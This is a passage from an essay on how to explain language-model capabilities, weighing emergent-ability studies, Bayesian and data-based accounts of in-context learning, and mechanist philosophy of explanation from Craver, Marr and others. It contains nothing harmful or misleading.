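Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size. Suppose the model's error on each token, measured as cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token), falls with the number of weights N as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting a token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting k tokens right is roughly

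exp(−k(N/c)^α).

For large k the curve looks flat and then steep, even though no term in this formula takes effect only above a particular model size. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. If mistakes tend to cluster, perfect answers will be more common than the formula predicts and the apparent jump will be gentler.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.001 has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions, and a reader would then conclude that it can't do the task at all.

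Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then counted how many tokens in the same outputs would have to change to correct each answer, and this number fell smoothly as models grew. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length at about the rate the formula predicts.

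Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that people had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a point only if the option the model rates most probable is correct. This figure would be stronger evidence if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules, since a rule used on more tasks will tend to account for more of the reported abilities. Another test avoids this problem. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities that the models gave to the options. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

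Berti and colleagues don't think the jumps have been explained away. They object that counting wrong tokens is a poor test of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the correct answer is 9724, it has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. This is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues need the count only to show that something improves steadily even when accuracy jumps. Berti and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Even with more test questions, accuracy on some arithmetic goes from under 10% to nearly 100% as models grow tenfold, and a logarithmic scale makes this rise look less sharp than it is. Wei and colleagues had also found sharp rises, even with partial credit, on a few tasks, including translation from French and ordinary sums with an altered rule (such as adding one to the result).

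The calculation explains many of the thresholds without any reference to the model's internal mechanism. It doesn't explain how a model comes to get a digit right 95% of the time, which we still don't know. A person who needs correct totals will also still find the large model useful and the small one useless. But someone who had started by looking inside the model might have spent years searching for a nonexistent switch that turns addition on.

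### Thresholds that survive a better measure

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found thresholds that remain when the measure is changed. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against training loss, the average error at predicting the next token, instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores.

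On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which cover examination questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. To check for an artefact, Du and colleagues rescored the examination questions using the probability that the model gave to the right option. This measure has no cut-off and doesn't require a string of correct tokens, so the p¹⁰ calculation can't apply to it, but the threshold stayed the same. The prompt format doesn't explain the threshold either, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four sets are harder.

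A threshold in loss can also produce a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of weights N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, N₀ is a constant and α is now positive. An ability that needs a loss below η then appears only in models with more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) weights. With more training text, a smaller model could reach the same loss, which is why Du and colleagues prefer to define emergence by loss.

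They found a bend in the curve more than a jump, since they describe the scores as climbing gradually once loss is low enough. The figure of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models. Loss doesn't always predict ability, either. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which, after a shift in the kind of data, two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

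More recent studies have reached different conclusions. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, only continuous curves that sometimes rose and fell like waves. But pooling the models could hide real jumps, because if each family of models jumps at a different size, the average over all of them will look smooth.

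Gu and colleagues (2025), however, found sharp transitions in controlled training. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical proportion of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times. The transition shows up in loss as well as in the number of correct answers, so the scoring rule can't have created it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly together in small models, which would be unlikely if each change were an artefact.

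Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest how both sides could be partly right. They trained between 200 and 250 small transformers of each size on tasks such as counting and addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting weights. Near the critical size, the models split into two groups, those that learned the task and those that failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successes rose smoothly. Anyone who trained only one model of each size, as developers of large models usually must, might therefore see a jump or a gentle slope by chance. The two groups also appeared in experiments with language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale. If this holds for much larger models, people will have to explain why training runs split into two groups, and the size at which one particular curve rose will matter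 much less.

Researchers have changed their account of what needs explaining without having to know how a model adds. At first it was a sudden jump in ability at a certain model size. Now it is the effect of a scoring rule in some cases, a bend in performance at a certain loss in others, and perhaps a split between lucky and unlucky training runs.

### One ability that accounts for the others

Description can also reduce the number of things that need explaining. Lu and colleagues, whose work Havlík disputes, tried to do this by separating what models can do with examples in the prompt from what they can do without them. They ran about 1,000 experiments, testing models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, models given no examples did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which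 a model can recall from memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that most supposedly emergent abilities are in-context learning, helped by memory and knowledge of language.

Models trained to follow instructions are a harder case, because they can often do a task without examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that an instruction triggers the same process as examples. Their evidence is that the tasks these models solve from instructions overlap heavily with the tasks other models solve from examples. The overlap fits their suggestion, but it would also appear if two different processes both succeeded on easy tasks and failed on hard ones.

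The results without examples can also be read another way. Removing the examples removes the clearest sign of what the task is, so a model that fails might lack the ability, or might have it but not use it because the prompt is unclear. In the second case, examples would be needed to bring the ability out, but in-context learning wouldn't fully explain it. Berti and colleagues add that the models are old, and doubt that the conclusion holds for the much stronger ones that followed.

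Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) build a general theory on this work in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They propose that a language model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the prompt directs it to the relevant patterns. They call this context-directed extrapolation. They reject the idea that models merely produce the most likely next word. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, although 11 is surely the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text. They also reject the idea that models have acquired advanced human-like reasoning.

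In-context learning is basic relative to this theory. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues review several accounts of how it works, including Bayesian inference and a process resembling further training, and say that their argument holds "regardless of the specific underlying mechanism". They argue that the model depends on patterns from its training on every account, and they support this with behavioural evidence. For example, models can continue a random sequence by repeating what followed the same token earlier, but they do this less well when the tokens were rare in the training text.

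This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but it limits what anyone can conclude. The shared point is weak, because any trained network depends on its training. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues draw much stronger conclusions from it, such as that models' abilities are predictable and controllable and won't grow without limit as training increases. Whether those conclusions are true may depend on the mechanism they set aside. A process that picks among stored tasks can't go beyond them, but one that works like a general learning algorithm might go far beyond the tasks in the training text.

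The theory could also be made to fit every result. If a model succeeds, its defenders can say the task was within reach of its training data, and if it fails, they can say the data was missing or the prompt didn't point to it. Testing the theory would require specifying beforehand which tasks are within reach. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues partly do this by recommending altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, on which models did worse than on the usual version. Their evidence ends with models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't show how much of that gap remains in newer ones.

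### Choosing what to describe

A critic may object that nobody can describe a model's behaviour first and look for causes afterwards, because the behaviour has endless features and choosing which to describe requires some idea of what matters.

The cases above support this. McCoy and colleagues compared a shift of 13 with other shifts because they suspected training data was the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens because they thought the real change was in error per token. Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against size, Du and colleagues plotted them against loss, and each choice reflects a view about which quantity matters. Even the formula that Holtzman and colleagues use to compare behaviours cannot be computed until someone chooses a range of prompts and a value for α.

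But these ideas concerned the training data, the scoring rule or the progress of training, not the parts of the network, and a researcher can act on them while treating the internal mechanism as unknown. A description also doesn't depend on the idea that prompted it. The models' poor results on unusual shifts would stand even if the explanation by training data were wrong, and a rival explanation would have to account for them too. Holtzman and Tan expect the two kinds of research to inform each other, with prompts revealing oddities and work on the network suggesting new places to look.

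The critic can strengthen the objection by asking what counts as the same capability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the scoring rule, the prompt and the mix of easy and hard questions, and if someone also checks the mechanism. All of these checks except the last are descriptive. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) goes further and treats the mechanism as decisive. A network may gain several capabilities at different moments while its average score rises smoothly, and a score may jump when no new capability has appeared. On this view, the only way to tell whether a new capability has appeared is to find out what has changed inside the network.

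Whether that is right depends on what "capability" means. If it means success at a task, we can establish it from the outputs, and two networks that add by different methods have the same capability. If it also includes how a network succeeds, the two networks have different capabilities, and even the most careful description of their answers will be incomplete until someone has looked inside them.

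## The view that a capability is unexplained until its mechanism is known

Mechanists hold that explaining a model's behaviour requires knowing which parts of the network produce it, what each part does and how the parts work together. Even a perfect description of what the model does would not, in their view, explain how it does it. Philosophers developed this account of explanation for biology, and others have since applied it to neural networks.

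### Entities and activities

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what the things do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and drifting and binding are activities. The organisation matters because the molecules can cross only if the cells are close together.

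A full explanation covers every step of the mechanism. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete until we can say what happens at every arrow.

This account competes with one that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, in which explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature and the circumstances. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, repeats a well-known counterexample. We can work out the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also work out the height from the shadow and the angle, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height, because the shadow does not cause the height. Machamer and colleagues say that explanations come from the activities behind regularities, not from the regularities themselves.

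Machamer and colleagues discuss only neurobiology and molecular biology, and they don't claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. The claim that in-context learning is unexplained until we know its mechanism therefore goes further than they did.

### An equation that predicts without explaining

The mechanists' favourite example of prediction without explanation is the nerve impulse, a rapid rise and fall in the voltage across a cell's membrane. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current I across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

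I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are currents of potassium, sodium and the remaining ions. V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. C and the G's are constants that describe the membrane, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which each current stops. n, m and h change with voltage and time and describe how easily potassium and sodium cross the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley could use this equation to derive the impulse's shape, speed, threshold and recovery period. They won a Nobel Prize for the work.

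Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that their equation for the flow of sodium into a nerve cell was only a description. They had in mind a mechanism in which sodium passes when three particles have moved into place and a fourth is not blocking the way. If m is the chance that each of the three particles is in place and h is the chance that nothing blocks the way, the chance of an open path is m³h. But they had used two variables for sodium because this made the curves easier to fit, and they thought that very different equations might have fitted equally well, so the good fit was no evidence for the particles.

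Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that biologists could explain the nerve impulse only after they found the proteins that open and close to let ions through, which took decades. Bertil Hille, one of the researchers, recalled that until 1973, prominent scientists at an annual meeting would ask anyone who said "channel" to state first that the word implied nothing about a mechanism.

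Hodgkin and Huxley's work also supports the view that careful description should come first. They established exactly what the membrane does and provisionally treated the reason as basic. Mechanists can accept this as a way to organise research, and would object only to the claim that the description already explained the impulse. Even so, the distinction between describing and explaining is not sharp. Craver grants that the equation has considerable explanatory weight when combined with knowledge of membranes and ion channels, and that Hodgkin and Huxley's own background knowledge amounted to a partial explanation. Mechanists could more accurately say that a capability is explained to the extent that its mechanism is known.

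### Sketches and guesses

Accounts of a mechanism can be incomplete or wrong, and the history of protein synthesis has examples of both. In the early 1950s, biologists did not know how cells put the amino acids of a protein in the right order. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram in 1953 that included the energy source and the place where the protein forms, but no step that could determine the order. Machamer and colleagues call an account with gaps like this a mechanism sketch.

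James Watson filled the gap in 1954 by adapting an idea from the physicist George Gamow. He proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each amino acid drops into a hole that fits it. The proposal was false, though it was easy to understand and agreed with the evidence at the time. Biologists soon found that most of the RNA at the sites where proteins form is very similar across species, so its holes could hardly account for the differences between their proteins.

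Craver calls an account like Watson's a how-possibly model if it describes parts that could produce the phenomenon but there is little evidence that those parts exist or work that way. A how-plausibly model fits what people know about the real parts. A how-actually model correctly describes the parts and activities that produce the phenomenon. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) treats these three grades as separate from completeness. The separation matters because an account can be detailed but fictional, or rough but right as far as it goes.

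Craver doesn't ask for every detail, because he thinks an ideally complete description would be useless to people, who cannot keep track of so many interactions.

Mechanists also need a way to tell whether a mathematical model describes a mechanism. David Kaplan and Craver require that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts of the mechanism, and that the relations between variables correspond to causal interactions between those parts. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, V corresponds to a measurable voltage, but in 1952 nobody knew of anything that m corresponded to. Xie and colleagues describe in-context learning as the language model inferring a hidden concept. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, this account explains how the network works only if something inside the network corresponds to that concept.

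Povich thinks the requirement is too strong, because we can learn something about a mechanism by finding out what it is not like. For instance, if researchers showed that an AI model translates equally well without its last ten layers, we would know something more about how it translates, even if they hadn't identified any part that does the translating. He would count a scientific model as explanatory if it gives roughly true information about whatever the phenomenon depends on.

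A related dispute concerns functional analysis, in which a psychologist explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. We might divide translating a word into working out the target language, finding the word's meaning and choosing a word in that language with the same meaning. Craver complains that philosophers who favour this method sometimes seem to accept any series of steps that leads from the input to the output as an explanation. A person can multiply by sliding two marked sticks along each other, but most people don't multiply this way. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver conclude that functional analyses are incomplete sketches of mechanisms, which describe what some parts must do without identifying those parts. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* disputes this, arguing that models of abilities such as recognising objects can meet the standards for good explanation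 without describing components.

Piccinini and Craver have a strong case if the steps in the analysis are supposed to happen inside the model. The claim that a network first identifies the target language is then a claim about its internal processing, and it is false if nothing in the network does this. Their case is weaker if the analysis is meant only to describe what the task requires.

### Mechanisms in neural networks

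The philosophers' definition transfers to neural networks fairly easily. The entities are components such as attention heads or activation patterns, and the activities are the operations they perform. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, say that the relevant mechanism is typically a circuit, the part of a network that causes its behaviour on a given task. They warn against inferring that a model can only predict tokens because it was trained to do so. People who make this inference mistake the goal of training for a full account of what the trained network does.

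Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. The explanation must have four properties:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains why the network gives the probabilities it gives. The software around the network, which may pick tokens, call other tools or combine several models, is a separate subject.
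- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist, as far as anyone can tell. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a series of causes, but there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without a gap. "Metals expand when heated" is a law, and citing it doesn't explain how a metal rod gets longer. A mechanism would be that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average space between them.
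- It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong. If someone says that a particular attention head does the translating, and the model translates just as well without it, they are wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways for an explanation to match a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is close to Kaplan and Craver's requirement, and it would distinguish between two networks that add correctly by different methods.

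The definition sets the boundaries of a field, so it can't show that only work within those boundaries explains anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful. They also describe the restriction to single models as a historical accident, and warn that explaining a model may do little to explain a complex system built around it.

To find what causes a network's output, researchers have to intervene on the network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a network to a pond into which someone has thrown wooden letters that spell a word. With good enough instruments, an observer might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Researchers can similarly train a second program to read a word's grammatical role from a network's activity, but this shows only that the information is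 present. To show that the network uses it, they have to change the activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X directly causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stayed fixed.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree with Holtzman and Tan that researchers should study behaviour and mechanisms together. They also reject the assumption that a network divides into parts in only one correct way. Biologists explain a nerve cell's part in a larger mechanism by its firing, and explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, without treating either level as the only real one. Similarly, we could explain a capability by groups of attention heads, and then explain what each group does by smaller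 parts.

Mechanists can use this pluralism to answer the charge that they must explain everything by single neurons, but it also makes Kaplan and Craver's requirement easier to meet. A researcher with enough freedom to choose what counts as a part could probably find something in a large network that corresponds to almost any variable. The requirement therefore needs support from interventions, so that a proposed part counts only if changing it has the effects the explanation predicts.

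### Grading an explanation of translation

To see how the grades apply to a language model, consider this prompt:

```
sea → mer
bread → pain
dog →
```

Suppose a model answers "chien", and its accuracy on many such prompts rises steadily with the number of examples. A graph of this rise is what Craver calls a phenomenal model, which summarises what happens without describing the parts responsible.

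Suppose someone says, "The model encodes the task from the examples and applies it to the new word." This is a sketch, because "encode" and "apply", like "process" and "represent", are what Craver calls filler terms. They are harmless as labels for work still to be done, but people who forget that they are labels will think they understand something they don't.

We can invent a more definite mechanism. Certain attention heads compare each English word with the French word paired with it, and put a signal for "translate into French" at the last arrow. Later layers combine this signal with the meaning of "dog" and make "chien" more probable. A transformer could work this way, so this is a how-possibly model. In another such model, the heads do not use the English words and detect only that recent answers were French. The meaning of "dog" makes many related words in several languages more probable,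 and "chien" becomes the most probable because it is also French.

Changing the prompt could help decide between the two accounts. The examples could be "hot → froid" and "big → petit", where the French words mean "cold" and "small", followed by the new word "up". If the network never compares the words in a pair, it should output "haut", as it does after ordinary translations. If it outputs "bas", meaning "down", it must be using the relation between the words in each pair. That would make the comparing account more plausible, but we would still not know which heads do the comparing.

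To find out, researchers could use activation patching. They would run the French prompt and record what the suspected heads produce at the last arrow. They would then run a prompt with German examples, to which the model normally answers "Hund", and replace the output of those heads with the recording. A switch from "Hund" to "chien" would be evidence that the heads carry a signal that determines the language. But both invented accounts predict this switch, so researchers would also need the experiment with opposites to tell whether the signal means "translate into French" or just "French".

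Even if both experiments succeeded, the explanation would still have gaps, such as how the heads compare two words. Craver also requires an explanation to cover the whole phenomenon, including the conditions that prevent or alter it. For translation, we would want to know why wrong examples do or don't mislead the model, why extra examples help and why it fails on some words. An account that works only for common nouns might be a how-actually model of translating common nouns, but we couldn't assume it explains translation in general.

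### Questions that a regularity cannot answer

A critic could still say that phenomenal models explain. On her view, Ptolemy's circles explain the motions of the planets, and Hodgkin and Huxley were too modest about their model. Craver admits that more historical examples wouldn't persuade her, so he argues from usefulness.

A regularity describes what happens under observed conditions. Someone who knows the mechanism can also work out what would happen if a part were missing or different, and so when the regularity would fail. We can use the graph of translation accuracy to estimate the effect of a fifth example, but not to predict whether the model would still translate if an engineer removed a tenth of its attention heads. We could predict that if we had a correct account of which heads matter.

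Craver illustrates the point with Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When the tube had a trap in its floor, only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch the peanut, those three still used the farther end, having learned a regularity without understanding why it held.

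A critic can answer that they had learned a poor regularity, and that a better one would have mentioned which way up the tube was. Regularities can also be used to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The graph of accuracy shows what would happen with a different number of examples, and Hodgkin and Huxley's equation could be used to predict the results of a wide range of experiments. Craver accepts that we can answer some of these questions with phenomenal models, so the advantage of knowing a mechanism is partly that we can answer more of them.

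The critic could go further and disable every attention head in turn, recording the results in a table. The table would show what happens when each head is missing, but it would hardly explain how the model translates. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that explaining consists only in answering questions about what happens when a part is missing. Machamer and colleagues have a reply, because they hold that an explanation must also describe what the parts do to produce the result, not just redescribe one regularity as a series of smaller ones. If we know that one head finds the French words and another passes the signal on, we can predict, without trying it, what will happen when both are missing or when the signal is altered. The table wouldn't let us predict this, because it records only what happens when heads are disabled one at a time.

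This is a good argument that a mechanism explains more than a description does, but it doesn't show that a description explains nothing. It mainly gives people a reason to look for the mechanism if they want to change the model or rely on it in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

### Where mechanisms stop

Mechanists face a problem too, because their explanations always end with parts that are left unexplained. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out". For example, molecular biologists explain how cells copy DNA partly by how molecules bond, but they rarely explain bonding by quantum physics. Where the explanation stops depends on the field and has changed over time. Seventeenth-century scientists accepted pushing and colliding as basic, and their successors added chemical attraction and electricity. Machamer and colleagues say there is "no logical story" about why some activities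 come to be accepted as basic.

But if biologists may take chemical bonding as basic, it's hard to see why people who study prompts can't take in-context learning as basic. They too have a field with its own interests and training, and find it convenient to stop explaining at some point.

Mechanists reply that the point where an explanation can stop depends on the field, but is always at a lower level than what the field is explaining. Biologists may stop at bonding when they explain how DNA copies itself, because bonding is something that the parts of DNA do. They could not explain the copying by saying that DNA has a basic ability to copy itself. Likewise, saying that a model has a basic ability to learn from its prompt does not explain how it does so.

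The reply answers that question, but it also allows some explanations to treat in-context learning as basic, which mechanists might not like. Suppose an engineer wants to explain how a program sorts customers' complaints. The program puts a few sorted complaints into a prompt, adds a new one and sends the prompt to a language model. In-context learning is an activity of one part of this larger mechanism, and the engineer may stop there for the same reason that the biologist stops at bonding. It is basic relative to her explanation, which accounts for the program but not for the model.

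Researchers may stop at something that no other field has explained yet, so long as they don't treat stopping as an explanation. Early geneticists explained a great deal by genes before anyone knew what genes were made of. The same reply applies if mechanists object that physicists can explain bonding, whereas nobody has a complete explanation of in-context learning. Mechanists can still insist that where a field habitually stops explaining doesn't determine whether a further question has an answer.

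Further questions about how a neural network works end at known arithmetic, whereas biologists may always find surprises below the lowest level they have described. So some mechanism certainly produces in-context learning, at least in the minimal sense that known operations in a known arrangement lead to the output.

Humans may not be able to understand a higher-level description of the mechanism behind a capability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that they can the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form says that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of neural networks, and the weak form says that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture on which mechanistic interpretability depends, and leave the arguments for and against it to others. If the principle is false of in-context learning, because the network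 relies on concepts that no human could grasp, then mechanists would have to say that the capability will always be unexplained for us. It still wouldn't be a brute fact, because the parts of the network would be producing it.

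## The view that a good explanation need not describe a mechanism

Some researchers want to explain what language models can do without having to identify the parts of the network responsible. They agree with mechanists that in-context learning needs explaining, but they think that facts about the task, the training text or the course of training can explain it. A biologist can similarly explain, without dissecting either animal, why sharks and dolphins have much the same shape even though sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals. Both have to swim fast, and water resists a streamlined body less than a blunt one.

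### Marr's three levels

People who hold this view often start from David Marr's scheme, which Holtzman and Tan also use. Its three levels are computational (what a system computes and why), algorithmic (the representations and procedure it uses) and implementation (how it is physically realised).

Marr's example was a cash register. What shoppers expect of a bill explains why it adds rather than multiplies. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper pays for them all at once or in two batches. Addition meets these requirements whether the machine works in decimal or binary, and whether it has cogs or transistors.

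Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies the scheme to language models and emphasises that an answer at one level doesn't settle the others. We know that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and we know the hardware and the arithmetic, but Kelly thinks we still lack a good account of the level between them. Kelly compares calling a model a pattern-matcher to calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why rivers form the drainage systems they do.

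Even at the computational level, "it predicts the next token" is an incomplete answer, because it describes what training rewards but not what a system has to work out to predict well. Several accounts of in-context learning are attempts to supply the missing part.

### When less detail explains more

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, report that most philosophers of explanation now accept that the best explanation of something need not be at the most fundamental level. They add that explanations at different levels needn't compete. Lightning and a discarded match are competing explanations of a bushfire, because if one started it, the other probably didn't. But lightning and a changing climate that makes extreme weather more common can both explain the same fire, and we understand it better if we know both.

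One reason to prefer a higher-level explanation is that an explanation should be proportionate to what it explains. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet triangle, "because the triangle was scarlet" is true but too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Similarly, if a hundred differently wired networks all learn from examples and share only their training text, a description of one network's attention heads includes a lot of detail that made no difference.

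Vagueness alone doesn't produce a higher-level explanation. Rounding every weight in a network to two decimal places gives a coarser description but no new understanding. Robertson and Wilson require a new level to have its own class of questions. Some philosophers, including Angela Potochnik in the same volume, reject talk of levels altogether, but the argument about the pigeon depends only on which facts made a difference.

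Mechanists can accept much of this, since Craver also thinks an explanation should omit irrelevant detail. They disagree with this view over whether an explanation can omit the inside of the network entirely.

### Inferring the task from the examples

The best-known account that does so is by Xie and colleagues. It begins with ordinary training text, such as short encyclopedia biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can predict the next word of such an entry much better if it has identified the kind of text, which it has to infer from the earlier sentences because the text isn't labeled. Xie and colleagues call this hidden pattern a concept.

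They then consider a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". The examples share a concept, and a model that infers concepts from documents can infer this one too and answer "Polish". Its prediction is an average over all the concepts it might be dealing with, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

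where the sum runs over concepts. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, because concepts may vary continuously.)

To see how this produces learning, suppose that only two concepts are possible. One is a list of nationalities, with a probability of 0.1 before the model has read any examples, and the other is another kind of text about people. Each example is four times as likely under the first concept as under the second. The odds on the nationality concept start at 1 to 9, and each example multiplies them by four, so they rise to 4 to 9, then 16 to 9, then 64 to 9. Suppose also that "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 under the nationality concept and 0.1 under the alternative.

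| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The network's weights stay the same, and the answer improves because the prompt provides more evidence about the task. If this account is right, in-context learning is much less surprising than it first appears. Training rewards only prediction, but good prediction already requires a model to infer what kind of text it is processing.

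Real prompts are harder to handle than this calculation suggests, because they don't look like the training text. An encyclopedia entry rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each join between examples is therefore misleading evidence, and Xie and colleagues had to show that the useful evidence can outweigh it. They prove that it does so if, for every rival concept θ,

Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

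Here θ* is the concept behind the prompt, and the sum runs over the tokens j in one example. KL_j measures how far the two concepts differ in their predictions for token j. The terms on the right are upper bounds on the error introduced by the unnatural start of each example and by the marker that separates it from the next. When the condition holds, the model's accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows. When it fails, the extra error still provably falls, under further assumptions, roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example.

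The proof relies on strong assumptions. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between hidden states, with each move depending only on the current state. The language model must have learned the statistics of this text perfectly. And the concept in the prompt must be one of those that generated the training text.

### Tests on an artificial language

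Nobody can list the concepts behind the text on the internet, so Xie and colleagues tested the account on an artificial language called GINC. They used five concepts to generate 1,000 documents containing about ten million tokens. They trained LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and small transformers on these documents, then gave the models prompts with up to 64 examples.

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When the training documents came from only one concept, extra examples didn't help, presumably because the network had never needed to infer the concept. In-context learning also failed when the documents contained every possible transition between tokens but in random patterns, which shows that the hidden concepts mattered and that variety in the text was not enough.

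The networks also failed on prompts from five new concepts. This failure fits the theory, whose proof covers only familiar concepts, but it raises doubts about how much the theory explains. If in-context learning only picks out a task from the training text, then the rule a model follows when it writes "ardengu" must have been in that text. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might get around this limit by learning general operations, such as copying and reordering, and combining them in new ways.

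The theory doesn't explain some other results. Xie and colleagues tested each set of four examples in all 24 orders, and accuracy varied by 10% to 40% depending on the order. The order can't matter in the calculation above, because multiplying the odds by the same factors in any order gives the same result. The full theory allows examples to affect one another, but it doesn't predict such large differences.

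The LSTMs also did better than the transformers. On one version of GINC, a transformer with 115 million weights got 85% of the answers right, and an LSTM with 28 million got 96%, although the transformer was slightly better at predicting ordinary GINC text. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may suit this data because they resemble hidden Markov models. They may be right, but this is a claim about the networks themselves. The theory describes an ideal predictor, so it can't explain why one imperfect network does better than another.

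### Properties of the training text

Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, explain in-context learning by the statistics of the training data, without assuming that the model infers concepts. They found that the capability emerges when items come in bursts instead of being spread evenly, and when there are many classes of item that each occur rarely. It was stronger when an item's meaning could change. Ordinary language has all these features. For example, a minor character's name may appear ten times in one chapter and nowhere else, and "she" refers to different people in different stories.

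Such data might favour using the context because storing facts about a name that will hardly ever recur does little to improve a network's predictions, while using what the character did a paragraph ago helps it predict the next sentence. Storing facts in the weights works well for common items whose meanings never change. Chan and colleagues found that a network could do both when the data followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and many are rare, as with words in natural languages.

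The evidence is causal because the researchers changed the training data and observed what the networks learned. This intervention meets Woodward's requirement, even though the researchers did not alter any part of the finished network.

However, the data were not sufficient, since in these experiments naturalistic data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks. Xie and colleagues did produce it in recurrent networks, but with different data, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the explanation has to mention both the data and the architecture, and we then want to know which features of the architecture matter.

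### New tasks from familiar operations

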